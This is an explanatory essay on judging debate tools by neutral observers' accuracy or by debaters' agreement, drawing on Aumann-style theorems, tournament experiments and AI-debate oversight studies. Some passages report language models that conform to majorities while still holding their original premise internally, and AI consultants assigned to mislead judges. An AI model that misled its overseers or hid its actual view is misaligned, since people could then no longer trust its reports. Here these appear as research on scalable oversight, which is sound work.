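# Judging debate tools by the accuracy of neutral observers or by agreement among the debaters

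## Two ways to tell whether a debate tool works

A debate-structuring tool is any software, rule or procedure that gives an argument a fixed form. Some are diagrams that put claims in boxes and use lines to show which claims support or oppose others. Others fix the order in which people speak, or assign one person to each side. Teachers, courts, city governments and internet forums all use such tools, and AI researchers have proposed a version in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. There are two common ways to decide whether a tool works. One is to check whether the people arguing come to agree, and the other is to check whether the beliefs of people who took no part become more accurate. A tool can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

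One example is the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's only nuclear power plant, which supplies about 9% of the state's electricity. Governor Gavin Newsom has decided not to extend its life beyond 2030. According to the KALW public radio programme *The future of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), supporters of the plant say that data centres and electric cars are driving up demand while the state still lacks enough round-the-clock low-carbon power. Opponents point to aging reactors, nuclear waste, earthquake risk and possible harm to renewables.

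Whether the plant should stay open depends partly on values, so consider a narrower question. Will California's power plants emit more carbon dioxide in the year after the closure than in the year before it? Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the plant use a debate tool to argue about this for an evening, and a hundred undecided readers then read the whole record.

One way to judge a debate tool is by participant agreement, which is how far the two debaters end up holding the same view, or say that they do. To measure it, evaluators compare what each debater believed before and after the debate and check whether the gap narrowed.

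The other scorecard covers the hundred readers. Each is a neutral observer, someone who reads or watches a debate without taking part or having a stake in either side. An observer who must give a verdict at the end is a judge, and a judge can be a person or an AI system. Scoring the verdicts requires an answer key, the independently known correct answer. Here the key would be the state's emissions figures, which won't be available until more than a year after the plant closes. Observer accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key or, if the readers gave probabilities, a score of how close those probabilities came to it.

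Even a high score means little without a baseline, which is the score that the same kind of observer gets without the tool or with a simpler aid. Suppose 80 of the hundred readers get the answer right, when about 50 would by guessing. If the baseline is 75 out of a hundred, from similar readers who spent the same time with an ordinary newspaper article, the tool accounts for five of the correct answers, not thirty.

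The two scorecards can combine in four ways. The table supposes that the figures eventually show a rise in emissions.

| | Readers become more accurate | Readers do not become more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Debaters converge** | Both come to expect a rise, and so do 80 of the readers. | Both settle on "no change" because they trust the same outdated forecast, and most readers follow them. |
| **Debaters stay apart** | The opponent concedes nothing, but has no answer when asked what will supply power at night. 80 readers expect a rise. | Each debater repeats a prepared case. The readers split evenly, or side with the better speaker. |

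If we scored the evening by agreement among the debaters, the shared "no change" would count as a success, and the debate in which nobody changed their mind and 80 readers got the answer right would count as a failure. Scoring it by observer accuracy would reverse both results.

### Whom each tool serves

The fair measure depends largely on whom the tool is for, and designers have had quite different users in mind.

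Double Crux is a technique for two people who want to work through a disagreement. Sabien (2017) described it in *Double crux* for the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning at workshops. The two people begin with a claim, A, which one accepts and the other rejects. They then look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree and which would lead either of them to switch sides on A if they changed their mind about it. If A is "middle school students should wear uniforms", B might be "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes". Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check.

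In Sabien's account, finding B counts as progress even before anyone has checked it, because the two people now agree about what their disagreement rests on. This is a participant measure, but an unusually demanding one, because it directs both people towards evidence. They could still be wrong that A depends on B. A third person might think that the case for uniforms depends on cost, and that the pair have agreed on the wrong test. The technique's promoters were modest about how finished it was. CFAR compared its write-up to a "folk recipe", and Sabien labelled *Double Crux*, a version for the center's handbook, "Preliminary/tentative".

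The Reddit forum r/changemyview also relies on participants to judge whether an argument worked. A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Under the rule quoted by The Next Web (2019), any user, not just the original poster, should reply to a comment that changed their view with a delta, the Greek letter mathematicians use for change, and explain what changed. A program counts the deltas and ranks the users who earn them.

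Malone (2017), reporting for NPR, followed one such award. Liz Weeks believed that a gift should do as much good as possible for the person who gets it, which favours cash, and 35 pages of replies did not change her mind. Then somebody accepted her premise but argued that people do not always know the best thing to buy for themselves, so cash does not always do them the most good. Weeks thought this was a very good point and awarded the delta. The award and its explanation show that she changed her view and why, but not whether her new view is closer to the truth. It is hard to imagine what the answer key would be for a question about the purpose of gifts.

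Pro-and-con trees have more varied users. The best known is Kialo, a website where a discussion starts from one thesis. Users attach arguments for and against it, and each argument can have its own arguments for and against, to any depth. Users can also vote on each argument. Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017), in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*, recommended it to students learning to argue, researchers who want to know why people hold their opinions, and scholars who want readers to see a paper as a set of connected arguments. In one of their examples, a doctoral seminar of 15 students split into two teams and produced 122 claims in a week on whether development aid harms international security. Chaudoin and colleagues reported that the students found this far richer than an ordinary seminar. They presented no results from their research on the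 platform, and they thanked members of Kialo's team for their comments. Enjoyment, the number of claims and votes all describe the people taking part. It is useful to know from a vote that an argument convinced someone, but an argument can convince many people and still be wrong.

Moderated debate can serve the speakers or the audience, depending on the moderator. A moderator who wants the speakers to understand each other will slow them down and have each restate the other's case, while one who works for the audience will interrupt rehearsed answers and press the speakers on where they actually disagree, even if that makes the debate less friendly.

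In a trial, by contrast, the advocates don't need to agree. Lawyers have a duty to their clients, and the process exists so that a judge or jury can reach a verdict. Similarly, the designers of AI debate make AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can reach the right answer.

Argument maps, which diagram a debate with boxes and lines, are especially hard to judge because their makers have promised both things. A map might help two people find the exact premise they disagree about, or it might help a stranger understand a quarrel that has run for years. In a 2026 public exchange about whether such maps are worth funding, the critic and the defender disagreed largely because they had different promises in mind.

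### The exchange between Alexander and Joyce

Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a grants programme that often receives proposals to "solve debate". He turns them all down. In May 2026 he gave his reasons in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, where he said he had watched a dozen such projects fail.

Alexander's main complaint is that real arguments do not fit on argument maps. Suppose that COVID lockdowns did hurt the economy. Whether they were bad still depends on how large the damage was, what other harms and benefits there were, which lockdown is under discussion, and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Even with those answers, a critic can say that the real issue was civil rights. Alexander thinks that adding more boxes helps a little, but that the map still presents a judgement of degree as a chain of logic and encourages people to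 attack a single link and claim to have won.

He also thinks that arguments rarely depend on a factual error or a textbook fallacy. Most people who are shown that a fact is wrong drop it and argue on other grounds. His example is a panel he had joined the year before on why people disagree about the risks of AI, where nobody had made an error that a map could flag. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people give weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion (a runaway improvement in AI), while others distrust theory and expect things to change slowly.

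A debate app is also useless until it has enough users that anyone who wants an argument can quickly find a willing opponent, and Alexander doubts that many people want to argue. He thinks they like attacking the other side or being told they are right. The closest thing to a success he could name was r/changemyview, which he described as a community rather than a mechanical change in how people argue.

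Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a non-profit that collects the arguments, claims and evidence on contested public questions and links them into large maps. Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, accepted much of the criticism. No app will settle fights on Twitter, and no map will change the mind of someone who does not want to change it. But the people in the argument were never the intended users, Joyce replied. The users are everyone else, such as the council member who must vote tomorrow and has not read the research, or the citizen who does not yet know what to think. The comparison Joyce offers is the record of a trial, which exists for the jury, the appeal court and later students of the case, and not for the two lawyers. (Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite the reply in Alexander's style, so the phrasing is not all Joyce's own.)

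The library had taken this position before. Two years earlier, You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024) had presented its work as a way for a single person or a committee to make better decisions. In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 076*, Joyce explained that the library does not try to convince anybody and never marks a claim as true or false. Its staff note whether they found evidence for a claim or lacked the resources to check it, and leave the conclusion to the reader. A map built on that policy contains no verdicts of its own, so only the readers' verdicts can be scored.

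Joyce's main example is a map of the Diablo Canyon dispute with 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. Researchers extracted these by hand from more than 5,000 references, including economic assessments, hearings on seismic safety and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. The map is too large to display on a screen, and it was unfinished when the grant ran out. Joyce treats its size as an answer to the lockdown example, because each further question about magnitude or comparison gets its own box and evidence. The boxes are connected by more than twenty kinds of links, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable" as well as plain support.

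The shortage of willing opponents matters much less if a map needs only readers, but two other parts of Alexander's case are harder to dismiss. One is the complaint about fit, because a map that distorts an argument will mislead an outsider at least as badly as an insider, who knows the subject and can spot the distortion. The other is the point about the AI panel, which Joyce concedes, that the crux of a real debate is usually how to weigh different kinds of evidence. A council member can use a map to find where that weighing has to happen, but still has to do it.

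A map can also be too large to read before a vote. Reading the Diablo Canyon map at thirty seconds per item would take about 49 hours, so nobody who votes tomorrow will read it. For such people, the library's staff condense the research into what they call a decision-making model. Council members rely on this shorter version, so its effect on readers most needs measuring.

Joyce's reply offers no such measurement. It lists people who have used the library's work or asked for it: a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator, university libraries, OpenAI's policy team, and more than thirty students who said that its methods gave them "new sight". Civic Tech Field Guide's *city level decision making tool*, an entry on the library's city-level tool, similarly reports that someone called the tool's impact "mindset shattering". These signs of demand and enthusiasm are some evidence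 against the claim that nobody wants such maps, but readers can feel that they see an issue afresh and still judge it no better than they would have after an hour with a good newspaper. Joyce also builds these maps for a living and asks for funding in the same reply, which is a reason to want a test by somebody else. Alexander had no measurements of readers either. His evidence was a dozen failed projects that had tried to do a different job.

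Before this exchange, Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, had remarked that debate mainly benefits third parties who have not yet settled on a conclusion, while the debaters themselves rarely change their minds. Davis's explanation is that people who have reached a conclusion keep looking for arguments in its favour. In a debate, two people do this for opposing conclusions, and a listener committed to neither can use the arguments that both find.

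That is a reason to expect observers to gain, but Davis acknowledged two problems with it. Whoever picks the question has done much of the thinking before the debate begins, and a debater who finds evidence for the other side has no incentive to mention it. If the opponent of Diablo Canyon finds a good study that predicts higher emissions after the closure, and the supporter never finds it, the hundred readers will not hear of it.

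## Why debaters can agree and still be wrong

Two people can agree on an answer far worse than the best their evidence allows, even if both are honest, reason without mistakes and want only the truth. So if the two debaters from the Diablo Canyon evening both settle on "no change" and are both wrong, politeness or bad reasoning need not be the cause. Economists worked out how this can happen by studying ideal reasoners, who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

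### How perfect reasoners agree too soon

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people with the same prior, which means that they assign the same probabilities before either learns anything private. Each then learns something and revises. Aumann proved that if their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling them to each other.

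Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working out what the other saw is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had, because 2/3 could mean one head from one toss or three heads from four. Even then, they will end up with equal probabilities if they keep exchanging revised ones.

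The theorem does not imply that the shared probability is a good one. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people who share a prior and take turns stating their probabilities will always come to agree, provided there are only finitely many things each could have learned. But they may not reach the probability they would have reached by sharing their information directly.

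A simple example with two fair coin flips shows the problem. Alice sees only the first coin, Bob sees only the second, and the question is whether the coins match.

| State (each has probability 1/4) | Alice's coin | Bob's coin | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | No |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | No |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Yes |

Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins match. With Alice's coin listed first, the four possible states are heads-heads (1), heads-tails (2), tails-heads (3) and tails-tails (4), so the coins match in {1,4}. Alice can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and Bob can tell {1,3} from {2,4}. If Alice sees heads, she knows the state is 1 or 2, and the coins match in only one of these, so she says "one half". She would say the same if she saw tails, and so would Bob whichever side he saw. They therefore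 agree immediately, and neither has a reason to change their estimate after hearing the other's. Yet if Alice said "mine is heads" and Bob said "so is mine", both would be certain that the coins match.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an equivalent example and adds an observer, Charlie, who hears the exchange and knows nothing else. With the two coins, Charlie's estimate starts and ends at one half. If Alice and Bob gave their reasons, Charlie would know the answer as surely as they would. Their opinions alone omit the information needed to find the answer, although the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

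Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that such cases are rare, as a small change to the example illustrates. Suppose the coins are slightly linked, so that two heads have a probability of 28% and the other three states 24% each. Alice now says 54% if she sees heads (28/52) and 50% if she sees tails (24/48), so Bob can infer her coin from her number. He could do the same with almost any uneven set of probabilities, but only if Alice states her number exactly and he knows what she would have said in every other case. If she says "about half", as most people would, Bob again can't tell whether she saw heads or tails.

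In actual debates, how the two people's evidence fits together matters more. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, proved that when ideal reasoners agree, they have pooled what they know, provided their private information is independent once the outcome is fixed. Two thermometers with unrelated errors meet this condition. Each is useful alone, and the second adds less once you have read the first. Frongillo and colleagues proved a similar result for evidence with such diminishing returns. The coins are different because seeing one is useless without seeing the other.

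Policy disputes often contain evidence of the second type. Whether California's emissions rise after the closure depends on whether demand grows more than clean supply. If the supporter knows only the demand forecast and the opponent knows only the construction schedule for new solar and batteries, each might honestly say 50%, though the two documents together would nearly settle the question. Even in the favourable theorems, accuracy means closeness to what the pooled evidence supports, so if both debaters rely on the same outdated forecast, pooling will not correct it.

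An observer also cannot safely infer much from a record of the debaters' changing positions. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) constructed a conversation in which two perfect reasoners state a probability of 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. They proved that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two such people, unless one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. Their 1982 paper includes cases in which two people repeat their conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. An evaluator who ends a debate after an hour could therefore mistake a temporary agreement for a final one, or wrongly conclude that the debaters would never agree.

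### Debaters with a side to defend

Real debaters have different priors, do not fully trust each other and usually have a case to win. The effect of having a case to win is hard to study in politics or law, where people tend to argue for what they already believe. Debating competitions avoid this problem because organisers assign sides at random.

For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran field experiments at four international debating tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions. In each round they learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and debated for an hour. They filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, just before each debate, and just after it, before they heard the result.

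The surveys measured belief in three ways:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.
- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that the side in favour of the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that the answer reflected the strength of the case and not their own skill.
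- **Attitudes.** They split money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion, choosing from nine possible splits.

Debaters had a better chance of a cash prize if they answered the first two more accurately. At the start of the tournament, the people who would argue for a motion and those who would argue against it did not differ in their factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes of preparation created a difference, and the debate did not remove it.

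| Gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence (online tournaments) | 6.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Charity split | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant, and neither was the charity gap before it. Schwardmann and colleagues had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so they could have missed a smaller reduction. Before the debate, the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Across all three measures, the average effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. But raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference to it, and the two sides were still 4.1 points apart when asked about the facts again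 on the tournament's second day.

The debaters had not simply ignored each other. In the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Political differences also shrank. Before the debates, people whose politics matched the motion leaned 4.6 points further towards it in their factual beliefs than other debaters did, and afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points. The same hour of speeches that reduced this gap left the gap between the assigned sides roughly where it was. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debaters spent the hour reinforcing their assigned side but not their politics, which many of them were arguing against. Nobody can randomly assign politics, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. Still, an evaluator who checked only whether the two sides converged would have concluded that the arguments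 had little effect, when the debaters' roles were a likelier explanation. (Roles cannot explain every failure to converge, since forecasters with no assigned side have also exchanged reasons at length and stayed apart.)

At the online tournaments, the researchers also asked the factual questions of the adjudicators, who knew the motion but had no side to argue. The adjudicators' average belief fell between those of the two teams, and their answers gave them a 69% chance of the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. This is some evidence that having a side makes people less accurate, but neither group did well, since answering 50% to every question would have given a 75% chance under the payment formula. The adjudicators answered before the debate began, so their results don't show whether watching a debate improves accuracy.

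### Agreement without better reasons

People may keep disagreeing after hearing good arguments because of their role in the debate, but social pressure can also make them agree without good arguments. Someone outnumbered in a meeting may go along with the majority to avoid a scene, and someone who has argued until midnight may say "fine, you're right" to get to bed. *Debate as an Educational Tool (2013)*, a book chapter, points out that students can also reach agreement through fallacious arguments because agreeing is an easy way to get good marks. A score based on participant agreement would count all of these agreements as successes.

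Researchers can use language models to study false agreement on a large scale, because they can run thousands of discussions on questions with known answers. In the usual set-up, called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, receive one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. There are no fixed sides and usually no separate judge. The final answer is the one most copies give at the end.

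In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic, and compared the majority answer after discussion with a simple vote on the first answers. Across seven tests, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% accuracy, the vote 77%, and the best form of discussion 74%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. On arithmetic, Qwen's first vote was right 99% of the time, but when every copy saw all the others' answers, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. On medical questions, discussion beat the vote by about two points at best for Qwen, with or without different personas such as doctor and psychologist, while for Llama the vote beat every form of discussion.

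Choi and colleagues explain the pattern by proving that, in their model of the process, each copy's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. They represent a belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose a copy has 6 of its 10 counts on the correct answer, so its belief is 0.6, and the copies it hears from also average 0.6. It reads five answers and adds one count for each. On average three will be correct, which gives 9 counts out of 15, or 0.6 again. A single discussion may move the copy's belief towards the correct answer or away from it, but the average over many discussions stays at 0.6.

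Discussion makes the copies' errors more alike, which can make the group less accurate. Suppose five copies each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If they answer independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the unanimous answer will be right only 60% of the time. An observer would probably trust a 5–0 result more than a 3–2 split, even though the process that produced the 5–0 result is less reliable.

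The proof depends on strong assumptions. Each copy must start the round with a belief equal to the average belief of the copies it hears from, and must count every answer equally, whatever the argument behind it. The model therefore leaves out reasons, which puts the copies in much the same position as Bob when he hears only "one half". If correct answers come with more convincing reasons, discussion can do better, as human groups sometimes do when one member can show the rest why an answer is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate (2026)* proves that belief drifts towards the truth on average if the copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct.

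More recent results are more favorable to discussion. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports on 6,925 discussions, each among three copies of the same model, using 14 models. In 253 of them, a correct majority became a wrong one. But the researchers calculated that keeping every group's first vote would have prevented 804 corrections as well as 251 such losses. For these models and questions, discussion was clearly better than voting immediately.

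The models vary widely around this average. Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 changed their answers at almost the same rate, but groups of Llama lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and groups of Sonnet only 2.2%. Groups of one version of Qwen lost nearly half of theirs. How often debaters change their answers is therefore a poor indicator of whether they are improving.

Debaters can agree and still be wrong partly because they tend to agree for the sake of agreeing. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap (2025)* reports that a prompt meant to fix this by rewarding models for being correct did not reduce the number of switches from right answers to wrong ones. *Silent Dissent (2026)* reports that models that yield to a majority still represent their original premise. If so, the agreement in the transcript may not reflect the information still inside the models, and an observer who reads only the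 final answers will miss the dissent.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is still evidence for a claim, and its strength depends on how much more likely the debaters are to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that California's emissions will rise, and then the opponent of Diablo Canyon concedes that they will. If the opponent would concede this 30% of the time when it is true and only 3% of the time when it is false, the reader should move from 50% to about 91%. If the opponent is exhausted and would concede it 60% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the reader should move only to about 55%. The supporter's agreement adds almost nothing, because the supporter wants the plant kept open and would have predicted a rise either way.

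A concession is most informative when the speaker stands to lose something by making it, such as the argument, a client or the respect of their allies. *Debate as an Educational Tool* notes that avoiding risky concessions is legitimate behaviour in a debating match. Either side can be expected to refuse to concede there, so a refusal reveals little, while a real concession is surprising enough to be informative. A debater can also give up a minor point to seem fair-minded, which risks little and should persuade nobody of anything larger.

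Independent starting points matter for the same reason. If a second opponent of the plant, working from different data, makes the same concession with the same probabilities of conceding, the reader's confidence can rise from 91% to about 99%, but it should stay near 91% if the second opponent is following the first. Some online rating systems similarly give extra weight to approval from people who usually disagree.

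In all these cases, besides knowing that the two sides agreed, the reader needs to know what each side stood to lose, where their information came from, and what changed their minds. A tool that records only the final positions leaves out most of this, even when the agreement is genuine.

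## How to measure whether observers judge better

Nobody can score the hundred readers of the Diablo Canyon debate until California publishes its emissions figures, which will take years. Researchers who want a result sooner use questions with known answers and recruit observers who don't know them.

Fiction is a good source of such questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The answer key was reliable, because earlier readers with unlimited time had all answered correctly, and the questions were hard, because most readers given only 45 seconds with the story had answered incorrectly. General knowledge was little help to the judges, who in 91% of the debates began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A researcher who doesn't check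 these opening probabilities can mistake what the judges already knew for an effect of the tool.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure facts instead. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research into them and gave up. Real facts are closer to what people argue about, but participants can look them up, though the researchers told them not to, and the answer key may contain errors. No outside expert checked the statements in this study.

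Each observer records a belief, preferably as a probability, before and after seeing the debate. Observers should be assigned at random to the tool or the baseline. If they choose for themselves, the keenest readers may pick the argument map, and the effect of their keenness will be mistaken for an effect of the map. Losing participants later can cause the same problem. Carro and colleagues kept 507 of roughly 690 recruits, excluding people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast. That is reasonable if every condition loses the same sort of person. But if impatient readers quit a long map and not a short article, the map group will end up more patient than the article group.

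Experimenters also need to balance sides and speaking order. If the debater with the right answer always goes first, a judge who picks the first speaker 60% of the time will score 60% even without following the arguments. Carro and colleagues therefore prepared every debate in both orders. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, ranked AI debaters by having them argue each question twice, swapping sides the second time, because some answers are easier to defend. Michael and colleagues noticed that the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write, which could reveal the answer to the judge, so they held back each speech until both were ready.

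### Counting corrections and mistakes

Once every observer has given two verdicts, the gain in accuracy is a subtraction:

accuracy gain = share who moved from wrong to right − share who moved from right to wrong

Suppose 40 of the hundred readers are right at the start. The debate corrects 25 of the 60 who were wrong and misleads 7 of the 40 who were right, so 58 are right at the end, a gain of 18 points. A second tool also changes 32 minds, but 16 in each direction, so 40 readers are still right at the end. An evaluator who counted changed minds would rate the two tools equally.

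At some public debates, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more votes wins. This measures persuasion rather than accuracy, because a side can gain votes whether it is right or wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views of the disease, the adviser changed 38.3% of verdicts and the debate changed 24.1%. But the adviser changed 22.9% of verdicts from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% for the debate, so accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points with the adviser and rose by 6.9 with the debate.

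The subtraction also shows where the difference came from, which final accuracy alone would not. The adviser corrected 15.4% of verdicts and the debate 15.5%, so the debate's whole advantage was that it misled fewer people. The experiment by Carro and colleagues has the same pattern. Debate corrected 19 of 92 readers and a single adviser corrected 16 of 80, about a fifth each time, but debate misled 4 and the adviser 18.

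### What to compare the tool with

A rise in accuracy after a debate isn't enough to show that the debate helped, because people can improve without any help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 38 of the 92 debate readers (41.3%) answered correctly before the debate. If they had all been guessing and had guessed again, their expected score would have been 50%. That rise of 8.7 points, with no debate, is more than half of the 16.3 points they gained. They weren't all guessing, since about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic and only 20% of those had the specific question right. Still, people who start with a wrong answer may also do better on a second try, and a group with few right answers has few that can change to wrong ones.

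A control group that answers twice with no help in between shows how much accuracy changes without the tool. If accuracy rises from 40% to 58% among the tool's readers and from 40% to 46% in the control group, the tool's estimated effect is 12 percentage points, not 18.

Carro and colleagues had no such group. They could compare the debate group with the readers who had a single adviser, but those readers started higher, at 51%. The debate group finished 9 points ahead of them and improved by 19 points more. If the difference in starting points was due to chance, the 19-point figure overstates the benefit of debate.

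There are several possible baselines, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the observer gets | What the tool's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Only the question | Everything the tool supplies, including plain facts |
| Source text alone | The documents, with no debate about them | The value of selecting and arguing about the material |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who argues for an assigned answer | The value of an opponent |
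| Double consultancy | Two advisers for opposite answers, neither of whom sees the other's case | The value of replying to the other side |

The no-help baseline, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the "naive judge", is easy to beat when observers know nothing about the topic, because any tool that conveys a few facts should help. Giving observers the source text sets a harder baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage in earlier studies shrank when judges could see the passage under discussion, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding the evidence rather than arguing over it. The equivalent test for an argument map would give a second group the map's main references and the same amount of time.

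Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, a system may learn only to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to represent this case. An adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will score 50%. The researchers gave the adviser twice a debater's character limit so that judges had as much to read per round as in a debate.

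The usual objection to comparing debate with consultancy is that researchers have ordered the consultant to mislead people, which makes debate look good. The comparison may also change as AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy could grow even if debate got no better. Elasky and colleagues preferred open consultancy, in which the consultant defends an answer it chose itself. This is closer to how people use AI, but it creates a scoring problem because the consultant is usually right, so judges can usually score well by agreeing with it.

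Arnesen and colleagues introduced double consultancy to find out how much of debate's benefit comes from rebuttal. It closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of debate's apparent benefit may come from hearing a case for each answer.

### Why more information can make people worse

More information cannot lower the expected score of an ideal observer, one who makes perfect use of evidence and knows how it was produced. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when somebody could produce the second by adding random noise to the first. An ideal observer could replace a debate record with pure noise and return to the no-help baseline, so having the record can't lower their expected score below that baseline. The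 record can still lead them to the wrong answer on a particular question.

Real observers are worse than ideal ones at ignoring uninformative advice. If an adviser is right half the time and sounds equally convincing either way, an ideal observer would keep their original belief. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who heard a single adviser lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. One small AI model in the same study went from 72% correct before reading the debates to 48% afterwards. Readers may also run out of time, forget the first half of a long transcript, or fail to allow for each debater picking quotations that help their own side. If observers reliably score below the no-help baseline, they would do better without the tool.

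### Scoring probabilities and uneven questions

The share of correct verdicts counts a correct verdict the same whether the observer was 51% or 99% sure. The Brier score, which takes confidence into account, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the observer gave to a claim and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Giving 80% to a true claim scores 0.04, giving 80% to a false one scores 0.64, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

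The formula also rewards honesty. If you believe a claim is 70% likely, you can expect a score of 0.21 if you say so, and worse scores of 0.25 if you say 50% and 0.30 if you say 100%. Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

Rahman and colleagues reported Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. If they used the formula above, the consultancy judges did worse than somebody who answered 50% to everything, even though 60% of their verdicts were right, because they were too sure of the other 40%. (Some researchers add up the errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score, so it is worth checking before comparing two studies.)

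Plain accuracy has a different problem when one verdict is right more often than the other. It works well in a debate between one right and one wrong answer, with the sides balanced. But suppose the judge has to say whether each of 100 proposed answers is correct, and 80 of them are. The first judge below says "correct" nearly every time. The second tries to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

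| | Judge who nearly always says "correct" | Judge who discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 78 | 62 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 1 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 77% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The first judge, who caught one wrong answer out of 20, scores higher on both accuracy and F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the F1 formula leaves out the wrong answers that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 partly fixes this by averaging the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". However, *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) found two formulas in use under that name, with results that can differ by as much as 0.5.

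The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

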